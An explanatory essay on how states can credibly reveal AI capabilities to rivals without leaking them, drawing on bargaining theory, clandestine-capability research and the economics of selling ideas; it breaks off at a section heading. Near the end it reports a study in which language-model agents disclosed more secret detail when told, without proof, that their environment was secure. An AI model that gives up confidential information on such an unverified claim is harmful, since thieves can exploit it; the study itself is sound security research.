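# How a state can credibly show a rival its AI capabilities without handing them over

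## What is the problem with showing a rival what your AI can do?

A state that holds a powerful AI system gains little from it in diplomacy unless other states believe that the system works. Suppose a government has a system that can break into a rival's military networks and shut parts of them down. The rival is pressing a territorial claim that it would drop if it knew this. The government can say nothing and keep the system for a war. It can announce the system and hope that the rival believes it. Or it can offer evidence, such as test results, a demonstration against a dummy network, or a session in which the rival's engineers give the model tasks. Better evidence is more convincing, but it also reveals more about which networks the rival should repair and how it could build such a system itself.

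Long before AI, political scientists studied half of this problem: how a state comes to believe another's claims about its strength. The usual starting point is James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fighting destroys lives and resources, so under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they sometimes fail to reach one.

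### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A, and A will accept any share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will accept any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The shares for A between those two limits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

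With even odds (p = 0.5) and a cost of 0.2 to each side, war is worth 0.3 to either state. Any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would. This range exists because fighting is costly, however lopsided the odds are. Fearon needs a few assumptions, chiefly that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and he thinks none of them very demanding.

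Now suppose A acquires an AI system that raises its chance of victory to 0.95, and only A knows this. A will no longer settle for less than 0.75. B still thinks the two sides are equally likely to win, so it will not concede more than 0.7. No division satisfies both, even though each has calculated correctly from what it knows. If B knew A's true odds, it would be willing to concede well over 0.75, because a war at those odds would leave it worse off than surrendering the whole prize.

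A's knowledge of its own system is private information, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. Fearon argues that private information alone cannot explain war, because A could simply tell B what it knows, and both would gain if the truth helped them avoid fighting. But each side also wants a good deal. If B concedes more to a strong opponent, a weak A has reason to pose as a strong one. A strong A may have reason to look weaker than it is, since revealing what it has could expose it to countermeasures or spoil a first strike. B knows all this, so it discounts whatever A tells it.

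### Why announcements fail and what makes a signal costly

A claim is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and a weaker or less honest speaker could make it just as easily. The same example gives an idea of how little cheap talk achieves. With the odds even again, B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B's own cost of war is 0.2, but it knows only that A's cost lies between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Asking for half the prize is safe. Asking for more gets B a larger share if A gives way, but leads to war if A's cost is low enough that it would rather fight. With these numbers, Fearon's formula puts B's best demand at 0.65, so a perfectly rational B runs a 30 per cent risk that A will reject the demand and fight.

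Suppose next that A can make a statement before B decides. Whatever its true costs of war, A would like B to demand less. If a statement such as "war would hardly hurt us" led B to demand less, A would make it whether or not it was true, so B would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that such statements change neither B's demand nor the risk of war, as long as B does not choose among its demands at random. His proof concerns hidden costs, but he applies the same reasoning to hidden capabilities. A government with a mediocre AI system can likewise claim to have an excellent one.

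In Fearon's example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon allows that talk can help where the parties meet often enough to care about their reputations, and other theorists have found bargaining situations in which it conveys a willingness to negotiate seriously.

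A costly signal is an action that a state of the claimed type can afford and a pretender would find too expensive. Expense alone is not enough, since a cost that both would pay equally readily separates nobody. Fearon lists five common methods:

- building weapons
- mobilising troops
- signing alliance treaties
- supporting troops in a foreign country
- creating domestic political costs that leaders will pay if their words prove false

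Mobilisation works as a signal because it makes war more likely, which a state that does not intend to fight fears more than one that does. Signals that work this way can therefore increase the danger they were meant to remove.

Most of these methods are better suited to showing a willingness to fight than to showing a particular technical ability. The most direct evidence of an ability is to perform the feat, which a state without the ability cannot do however much it spends. The main drawback for a state that has the ability is that the demonstration gives away information. Leakage is whatever a rival learns from a disclosure beyond the claim it was meant to support.

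Japan faced a version of this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat it, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew what a decade of reform and training had done for its own army. On Fearon's reading, most historians of the war think that Tokyo would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, finds the same trade-off in long peacetime rivalries, where a state can gain politically by signalling a secret capability but risks making it less useful in war.

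### Does the argument fit AI?

Fearon doubted this part of his own theory. If hidden capabilities often mattered, he reasoned, leaders would revise their estimate of an opponent's strength whenever the opponent refused to back down, and diplomatic records would show them doing it. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders frequently revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He suspected that disagreements about power arise more often because war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions.

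AI involves both secrecy and complexity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. But to the extent that complexity is the cause, disclosure is a weaker remedy than the bargaining model implies, because two governments can study the same test scores and still disagree about what those scores would mean in a war.

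In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, because ambiguity invites miscalculation. Fearon instead argues in the same volume that such AI will not overturn the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, all-out war would still be so destructive that both sides would prefer some range of settlements to fighting, even if they disagreed wildly about who is ahead in AI. Mistaken estimates would then do most of their harm in disputes that both sides expect to stay below the nuclear level, where fighting would do less damage and the range of acceptable settlements is therefore narrower.

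### Possibility, method and means

A disclosure can give a rival three things. The first is possibility, the knowledge that a machine can do the task at all. A rival that had doubted this now knows that spending money on the problem could pay off. The second is method, which includes the algorithms, the training procedure and the kind of data used. The third is means, the finished model and anything else needed to run or rebuild it, such as source code, data and chips.

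Possibility is the hardest thing to hold back, because a state cannot persuade a rival that its system breaks into hardened networks without also revealing that such a system can exist. In principle, the state can make the claim without revealing its method or handing over the means. A developer can publish a description and test results while keeping the model to itself, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026. But a sceptical rival will ask for details, and details tend to be about method. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem in the sale of ideas, where a buyer cannot value an idea until the seller discloses it, and by then the buyer already has it.

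The harm from a leaked method depends on who receives it. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the remaining differences between them come mainly from unequal access to computing power and data. If so, a leaked method would help a rival with large data centres far more than one without them. A state's lead may also be short. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that freely downloadable models match the capabilities of closed systems within a few months. It is far from certain that military capabilities spread nearly that fast, since the comparison concerns models that companies have released. But if they do, secrecy would protect a state's lead for less time than it might expect.

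### Strength and restraint

So far A has wanted B to believe that A is strong. A may also want B to believe that it will not build a certain capability, or will not use it against B. Showing this restraint requires a different kind of evidence. A post from the Future of Life Institute makes a related distinction between technical information about AI, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. A demonstration provides almost entirely technical information, so it shows what a system can do but little about what its owner intends.

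Proving its strength also makes it harder for a state to reassure a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might assure other nations that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. A rival may doubt that AI can confer such a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it that way. The more a rival doubts these points, the less the United States has to do to reassure it. A state that proves its strength removes some of that doubt, so it has to offer stronger assurances.

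Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem. Two states can agree exactly on their relative strength and still fight if one is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit the change. The weakening state attacks early because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Better information does not help with this, and good evidence of a rival's coming strength may make it worse. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's causes to the approach of superintelligence and judges the commitment problem more serious.

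### Who is doing the showing

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor that knows its own strength and decides what to reveal. Patell and Guest note that in the United States, companies rather than the government seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. The government can buy what it needs, and has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. But the companies publish for their own reasons. Bostrom notes that firms do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill that lets them keep up with advances made elsewhere.

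A rival may not distinguish between a company and its government. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman play at the board game Go, was built by DeepMind, a London-based company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A firm that publishes a result for scientific credit may therefore send a strategic message that no government chose, and may also reveal its methods. A government that wants to send its own message has to get the evidence from a firm that may not want to share it.

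The firm can mainly offer weights, model access and evaluations. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Model access lets someone send a model inputs and read its outputs while the weights stay on the owner's computers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, run by the developer or an outside body.

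## When does a state gain by revealing a secret strength?

In the earlier bargaining example, A already had a secret AI system, and the trouble began when B underestimated it. The example didn't explain why A would keep the system secret when it could have armed openly. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models how such secrecy can arise between two states that start with no secrets from each other. Each state invests in its military, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight a war whose outcome depends on what they have built. The paper shows that, across a large class of such models, both states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

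### A worked example of secret arming

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. In this example, only A decides whether to arm, which keeps the arithmetic short.

The prize is again worth 1, and war costs each side 0.15. Arming costs A 0.10 and raises its chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.7. Not counting what A has already spent on arms, war is therefore worth 0.35 to an unarmed A and 0.55 to an armed one. B cannot see whether A has armed. It makes one final offer, and A either accepts or fights. B has only two sensible offers: 0.35, the least an unarmed A will accept, and 0.55, the least an armed A will accept. The table gives the results after subtracting the cost of any arms.

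| | B offers 0.35 | B offers 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A has not armed | Peace: A gets 0.35, B gets 0.65 | Peace: A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 |
| A has armed | War: A gets 0.45, B gets 0.15 | Peace: A gets 0.45, B gets 0.45 |

If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 0.55, and A would have done better not to spend money on arming. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 0.35, and A would gain by arming in secret and fighting. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes between its options with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own.

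Let q be the probability that A arms. The low offer gives B an average of 0.65(1 − q) + 0.15q, while the generous one gives it 0.45 for certain. These are equal when q is 0.4. Let g be the probability that B makes the generous offer. An unarmed A expects 0.35 + 0.20g, and an armed A gets 0.45 whichever offer B makes, so g must be 0.5. War breaks out when an armed A receives the low offer, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

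If B could watch A arm, A would get 0.45 by arming and 0.35 by not arming, so it would always arm. B would always offer 0.55, and there would be no war. In this example, both sides average 0.45 whether A arms openly or in secret, but under secrecy A arms less often and war sometimes breaks out.

### What an armed state gets by revealing

If A has already armed and proves it, B learns enough from the proof to take countermeasures, which lower A's chance of victory by an amount d. War is then worth 0.55 − d to A.

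If B makes final offers as before, it will offer exactly 0.55 − d once A has revealed its strength. An armed A that kept quiet would have got 0.55, either from a generous offer or by fighting. So revealing gains A nothing even when d is zero, and any countermeasures make it worse off. Revealing removes the risk of war, but B gets all of the benefit.

A gains by revealing its strength only if it receives part of the 0.30 that the two sides together save by not fighting. If they split that saving evenly, A gets its war value of 0.55 − d plus 0.15, or 0.70 − d. If A had kept quiet and B had believed it was unarmed, an even split would have given A only 0.50, and A would have fought for its 0.55 instead. A therefore gains by revealing when d is below 0.15. More generally, if A can secure a fraction s of the saving, d must be below 0.30s. A state with a weak bargaining position therefore gains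 very little by revealing a secret, even one that is almost immune to countermeasures.

If armed states usually reveal that they are armed, a rival will take silence as a sign of weakness, so every state with something to show faces pressure to show it. In many models with verifiable evidence, this pressure leads to complete disclosure.

### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) explains why the pressure may fail. In its model, a big power is deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power can invest in advanced weapons, with some chance of success, and can then admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove, which never wants to attack; a hawk, which would attack even an armed opponent; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

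If the small power always discloses what it has, it is certain to invest in weapons, because opportunists would attack if they knew it had none. If it never discloses, the possibility that it has weapons gives it some protection, so it has less reason to buy them. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack.

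In the model, a small power that does have weapons may keep quiet about them because displaying them could provoke an attack. The model assumes a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning someone who might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. Such a leader values the weapons more than an ordinary one does. Displaying the weapons proves that the small power has them, but it may also lead the big power to conclude that the leader is crazy and attack.

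Whether this ambiguity helps depends on what the weapons cost. If they are so expensive that an ordinary small power would not buy them even if it could hide nothing, inspections are clearly better. At somewhat lower costs, ambiguity can prevent enough arming to benefit every type of big power. At still lower costs, it prevents too little arming, and some opportunists would rather know whether they can safely attack. The small power may also lose from ambiguity, because an opportunist will sometimes attack it by mistake when it is armed.

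*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) is less favourable to secrecy. In its model, peace prevails when military investments are perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from any large and rapid build-up. When a rival might miss the investment, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. The model seems to differ from Baliga and Sjöström's mainly in its timing. In theirs, the big power cannot intervene until the investment has succeeded or failed, so openness does not discourage arming in the same way.

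*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli, Ramsay and Squintani, 2019) examines how institutions that settle disputes peacefully affect arming. A mediator or forum might reduce the risks of secrecy, but it could also encourage states to arm before a dispute begins. Fear of war can discourage a state from arming and picking quarrels, and these institutions weaken that fear by making war less likely once a dispute has begun.

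### Pretending to be weak

A state whose strength is secret may also be tempted to feign weakness. In late November 1950, the American command in the Far East estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops in Korea. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border, hiding them from aircraft by day. Its counterattack shattered the UN offensive. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that China hid this force because a visible deployment might have deterred the Americans from advancing, but would also have exposed the troops to American air power if deterrence failed.

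A state with a secret strength wants its rival to think it strong while they bargain but weak if they fight. In Slantchev's model, the state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and a rival that rejects it decides whether to mobilise further before fighting. A large demand reveals strength, so a rival that rejects it will mobilise further. A modest demand gains less if accepted, but a weak state would make it too, so a rival that rejects it goes to war without mobilising further. The strong state therefore sometimes makes the modest demand.

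An example with invented numbers shows why the deception stops working if the strong state uses it too often. Suppose a strong state would beat an unprepared rival with probability 0.8 and a prepared one with probability 0.6, while a weak state would do so with probabilities 0.4 and 0.35. Preparing lowers the rival's payoff by 0.10, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.15, as before. The rival should prepare only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is more than one in three. If the rival starts out thinking the chances are even, the strong state can make the modest demand up to half the time. If it did so more often, the demand itself would make the rival suspicious enough to prepare.

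Raising the strong state's chance of beating an unprepared rival to 0.9 makes surprise more valuable, but it also gives the rival more to lose by not preparing. The rival now prepares if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of facing a strong opponent, so the strong state can hide its strength only a quarter of the time.

A rival therefore cannot safely treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. A government that never demonstrates an AI system may have nothing to demonstrate, or may be saving a very good one for a war. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a serious disadvantage in a crisis because they find it hard to conceal their resolve.

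### Which secrets can a state afford to reveal?

In the worked example, a single number, d, stands for everything that B learns to counter. Green and Long's theory helps estimate d for a real weapon. It deals with clandestine capabilities, which are military capabilities that become less effective once the adversary knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not. Most earlier work held that states have little incentive to signal such capabilities, but Green and Long qualify that view in the case of long peacetime rivalries.

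In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) argue that whether a state gains by revealing a secret capability depends on two variables. One is how unique the capability is, meaning how little else the state has that could do the same job. The other is how well the adversary could respond once it knew. They illustrate the extremes with two cases from the early 1980s.

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. It promised a large advantage in war, and the Soviets could apparently fairly easily repair the weaknesses it exploited. The theory predicts that a state will hide such a capability, and the United States did not signal it.

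After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration made public its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications. The theory predicts disclosure in this case. The ability to intercept this low-level voice traffic was useful but far from unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces had enough power within the bureaucracy to resist an overhaul.

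Both variables affect d. If the adversary responds slowly or badly, A's chance of victory hardly falls. If A has another way to do the same job, it can lose one method and still fight nearly as well. Either condition is enough to keep d small, so disclosure is most damaging when a capability is both irreplaceable and easy to counter. But neither variable measures how much of the gain from peace A can secure, so even if A's capability is replaceable and hard to counter, A could still get nothing for revealing it.

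The evidence for the theory is suggestive. The account of CANOPY WING depends on one side's intelligence sources, and Green and Long offer their explanation of the airliner case only as a possibility. The administration also wanted to expose a Soviet lie about shooting down the airliner, which is a different aim from persuading Moscow that American forces were stronger than it thought.

Green and Long's main evidence is an extended study of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, and they find that it confirms their predictions. The United States tracked the submarines very well in the 1960s but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would respond by making them quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away. Green and Long recount that the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and that the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking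 ability it lost. This is good evidence that countermeasures can seriously weaken a capability once it is exposed. Because the secret leaked through espionage, however, the episode is weak evidence of what a deliberate signal could have gained.

A state may be able to avoid some of the trade-off by revealing what a weapon does but not how it works. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's study in *Article Review 145*, argues that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical data secret. Green and Long suggest disclosing a capability while deceiving rivals about the mechanism behind it, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft.

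Secrecy also causes problems inside government. Holmes points out that forces may use a weapon badly if they never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which some participants learn only that a secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officials who know so little about a capability cannot easily plan around it or judge when to reveal it.

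### Imitation by the rival and by others

Other states may copy a revealed capability as well as counter it. Allison and Herzog responded to the theory in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long about the risks of a technology spreading from its first owner to others (technological diffusion).

A countermeasure takes away some of A's advantage, but a copy can also give the rival a new way to attack A. Copies may also appear in countries that A was not trying to impress, so a display meant to deter B could arm C. In the worked example, if imitation reduced A's chance of victory by a further 0.10, the limit on d would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. If C benefited instead, a calculation about B alone would leave out the loss to A.

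Diffusion also makes uniqueness harder to interpret. The theory favours revealing a capability that its owner can easily replace. But a capability may be easy to replace because the underlying technique is simple, and then a rival may find it easy to copy too. A defender of the theory could count imitation under the second variable, as another way for the adversary to respond. That works reasonably well with a single rival but less well when many states are watching, because a state that cannot counter a capability may still have the engineers to copy it.

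### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long's argument is about long rivalries. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is about crises, which are shorter and more dangerous. In its formal model of an aggressor and a defender, a rational state would reveal a secret capability in three situations.

- **Substitution.** One state is much stronger than its rival realises. Revealing a new weapon corrects the mistake and takes the place of more direct military pressure.
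- **Reducing risk.** The two sides are comparable in strength, but a leader who feels he is losing gambles on brinkmanship. A display reminds him how badly the gamble could turn out and buys time to negotiate.
- **Compensation.** A state's equipment has performed badly in a war elsewhere, and rivals are lowering their estimate of its strength. The state reveals something new to raise it again.

Suppose China imposed an air and naval quarantine on Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues argue that, under the logic of substitution, the United States should reveal a sensitive capability only if it was confident that it had the military advantage, alone or with allies. If the two sides were closely matched and China's leaders were gambling because of economic decline or rivalries within the leadership, revealing the capability could still make sense as a way to reduce risk. Because the purpose would then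 be different, the United States would need excellent intelligence about those leaders.

From the compensation case, they predict that Russia, given its performance in Ukraine, will be more likely than the United States to show off new weapons in the coming years. The case also implies that a state can gain from a rival's embarrassment without revealing anything itself. If American forces appear to struggle against drones in the Middle East, China has less reason to reveal a secret weapon during a crisis over Taiwan.

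Substitution fits the bargaining model closely, since it removes a mistaken belief about strength. Reducing risk is less reliable, because it works only if a leader who is already misjudging the odds responds sensibly to new evidence about them. Compensation is harder to make credible. A state whose forces have just performed worse than expected has an especially strong motive to exaggerate, so its rivals have good reason to distrust the display. It therefore needs better evidence than other states do, and risks more leakage in providing it.

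In all these situations the rival has to notice the display and revise its view of the military balance, so Jensen and colleagues want diplomacy and other communication to accompany the display. They also warn that pressure to reveal a capability could escalate a crisis or give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

### How does an AI capability score?

Whether a state gains depends on what exactly it reveals. Suppose A's model has found a way into one of B's military networks. If A shows B how it got in, B can probably close that route, so the technique scores badly on the second variable. But if the model can readily find other routes, A can replace what it has lost, and d is small. If the model found this route by luck and cannot find another, the technique resembles CANOPY WING, and A should keep it secret for as long as it hopes to use it.

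The general ability to find such routes has nearly the opposite scores. It may be hard to replace, because A may own only one model that good. But to remove it, B would have to strengthen many systems at once rather than fix a single fault, perhaps through military bureaucracies as resistant to change as the Soviet air defence forces were. So d could again be small, at least in the short run. Both cases favour a disclosure that establishes the general ability and gives away few particular techniques, provided that B would find it convincing.

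Copying is probably the bigger danger, and how serious it is depends on what A's lead consists of. An economic model from RAND, an American research organisation, represents a race for artificial general intelligence as several gaps between a leader and a follower, including gaps in the quality of the technology, how widely it is used and computing hardware. A leaked training method would directly narrow only the technology gap. But in the model, better technology encourages wider use, and wider use brings experience that improves the technology, so an early leak could matter more than its immediate effect suggests.

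A short lead makes secrecy less valuable, but it also reduces what A can gain by revealing, because B may stall until it catches up. Revealing is most attractive when the dispute will be settled before B catches up.

Even then, A must be able to use B's new respect to get a better settlement. It also has to consider what B will infer about its intentions. A might see a system that can disable military networks as a deterrent, while B sees it as preparation for a first strike. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, that kind of inference is enough to make an armed state keep quiet.

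## What does the sale of ideas teach about disclosure?

A state that proves a secret strength to a rival may hand over part of it. Inventors run a similar risk when they show an idea to a possible buyer. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox", because once a buyer knows what the information is worth, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists have worked out several ways for inventors to get paid anyway.

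A buyer who must pay for an idea before seeing it has to guess its value. Arrow suggests that he may go by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half the ideas for sale are worth 100 million dollars to the buyer and the other half are worth nothing. If he cannot tell them apart, he will pay at most 50 million for one. Inventors who could earn 60 million from a good idea without him will refuse that price, so only worthless ideas will remain for sale.

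An inventor who reveals an idea before being paid depends on the buyer's honesty. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude at sea. After he revealed it, officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he waited forty years and needed the king's help to collect it.

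### Legal protection and reputation

If the law gave inventors complete control over the use of their ideas, they could show those ideas to anyone and the paradox would disappear. Patents provide some of that control. Arrow thought legal rights could be only "a partial barrier", because it is hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. Products also reveal some of the ideas behind them, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anton, Greene and Yao cite a 1981 study of 48 innovations, about 70 per cent of them patented. Competitors had imitated about 60 per cent of the 48 within four years.

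A confidentiality agreement can protect an idea that no patent covers. The buyer signs before hearing the idea, and the inventor can sue if the buyer then uses it without permission. Yet *Attracting skeptical buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) points out that inventors often waive this protection because insisting on it drives sceptical buyers away. A buyer who signs takes on a legal risk for an idea that may be worthless. Suing is also expensive, and theft of an idea is hard to prove. Stephenson and colleagues cite research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never formed, perhaps because the entrepreneurs feared imitation.

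Reputation can partly substitute for legal protection. A company that buys ideas regularly has a reason not to steal them, since inventors would take their next ideas elsewhere. This fails if one idea is worth more to the company than all its future dealings with inventors, or if nobody can detect the theft. An inventor may also be able to show the idea to someone less tempted to steal it. Anton and Yao suggest in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005) that a venture capitalist can assess an idea and has a weaker incentive to take it than a company that would use it directly.

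### Revealing part of the idea, or all of it

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models an inventor who has no legal protection for an idea and faces two competing buyers. The inventor's know-how raises a buyer's chance of developing a successful product, and a buyer earns a prize only if it alone succeeds. The inventor first reveals part of the know-how, which both buyers can use freely, and they then bid for the rest. Under the winning contract, the buyer pays the inventor a large sum if it earns the prize. Otherwise, the inventor pays the buyer a fixed amount, called the bond.

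An example with invented numbers shows how the model's formulas work. The prize is 100 million dollars. Each buyer has a 20 per cent chance of success with its own knowledge and would have a 60 per cent chance with all of the inventor's. If the inventor can afford a bond of 5 million, then in the model it reveals enough to raise both buyers' chances to 50 per cent. The buyers correctly infer from this that the full know-how would give them a 60 per cent chance. The buyer that wins the full know-how pays the inventor 45 million if it alone succeeds and collects the 5 million bond otherwise. It has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and the other buyer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, so it has a 30 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed and earning the prize. The inventor can therefore expect a net 10 million on average.

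A seller whose know-how gave only a 50 per cent chance of success could pretend to have more by revealing all of it, and could obtain the same contract. But the winning buyer would then learn nothing more and would have a 25 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. The seller would expect to earn 7.5 million, no more than it could have earned by honestly revealing less.

An inventor who posts a larger bond can reveal less before the sale and expect to earn more. With no bond, the inventor has to reveal everything to be believed and earns nothing. With a bond of 10 million, the inventor needs to reveal only enough to raise the buyers' chances to 40 per cent, and expects to earn 20 million. With a bond of 20 million, the inventor can reveal nothing until the sale and expects to earn 40 million.

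In the model in *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994), an inventor with little money can instead reveal the whole idea to one buyer and then negotiate. The buyer could use it without paying, but the inventor could still tell the buyer's competitor and turn a monopoly into a duopoly. This threat is credible because, as Anton and Yao explain in their 2005 review, the inventor and the competitor can make a deal that benefits both if the first buyer offers less than roughly what a duopolist would earn. The first buyer therefore offers a contract that makes it worthwhile for the inventor to stay silent, and even an inventor with almost no money can expect a sizable share of the idea's value.

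Neither method needs a court to protect the idea itself. But both need one to enforce contracts that tie payments to the buyer's profits.

### A program that can forget

Stephenson and colleagues look for a way to let the buyer inspect an idea without keeping it. In their model, an idea is worth v if the buyer invests in it, and the inventor could realise a fraction a of that value without the buyer. Suppose the inventor openly reveals a part worth x. If the buyer pays a price P for it, the buyer gains x − P and the inventor gets P + a(v − x). If the buyer takes it without paying, the buyer gains x and the inventor gets a(v − x). The buyer therefore does better by not paying whenever P is above zero. The inventor foresees this and reveals nothing, so the inventor gets av and the buyer gets nothing.

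In the protected version, each side sends an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program privately and certifies which program it ran. The inventor's agent explains the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a limited budget, and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. If either refuses, the program deletes everything. The buyer can no longer take the idea without paying, so the inventor has no reason to hold any of it back. The agents split the gain from the deal evenly, which gives a price of v(1 + a)/2.

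Suppose an idea is worth 80 million dollars with investment and the inventor could make 40 million alone. If the inventor openly revealed half of it, the buyer could take 40 million worth of know-how for nothing and leave the inventor with 20 million. With the sealed program, the buyer pays 60 million for an idea worth 80 million. Each side is 20 million better off than without a deal.

This result assumes that the agents make no mistakes, and the paper then relaxes that assumption. The inventor's agent can only err by revealing too little, which makes the deal smaller but leaves the inventor no worse off than without the program. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. In one example, ideas are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the inventor's share is 60 per cent, and the buyer's agent is equally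 likely to offer too much or too little. The buyer still profits on average until the errors reach 0.6 in either direction, or 0.4 if the agent has no budget limit. Half of the deals still fail, because the inventor's agent refuses every low offer.

The buyer can tolerate less error when the inventor's share is larger. For the 75 per cent share in the 80-million-dollar case, the same calculation gives error limits of about 0.29 with a budget and 0.25 without one. Stephenson and colleagues also assume that errors do not grow with the complexity of the idea. That assumption is doubtful for an AI system, whose performance against unfamiliar networks is hard for anyone to predict.

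The chips may fail as well. To make theft harder, the paper proposes dividing the secret among chips from several suppliers. It estimates that if at least three of five suppliers had to collude to steal the secret, this could protect one worth about a billion dollars. The estimate depends mainly on how much business the suppliers would lose if caught, and the paper describes its assumptions as "somewhat ad hoc". An inventor with a more valuable secret should reveal only as much of it as the hardware can protect.

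### Do the agents know when it is safe to talk?

The arrangement works only if the inventor's agent speaks freely in a secure environment. A language model performs the same computation on a sealed chip as on an ordinary server, so it has to judge its surroundings from the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten models the inventor's role and varied the textual evidence about their surroundings. Across ten inventions and 2,000 runs, another model scored how much of the secret detail each reply revealed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

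| Evidence given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a security check that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a security check that failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had only the statement. A passed check had little effect on average because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. The unsupported statement alone raised disclosure by almost half, and a thief could easily make such a statement.

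Bottazzi and Park used no real secure hardware. They also treat disclosure as a measure of how safe the model believes it is, although a model might also hold back for bargaining reasons. The inventor could avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software to check the chip's certificate before sending in the agent, but this would not help if the agent still stayed silent. In their earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under the sealed arrangement.

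### Which remedies work between rival states?

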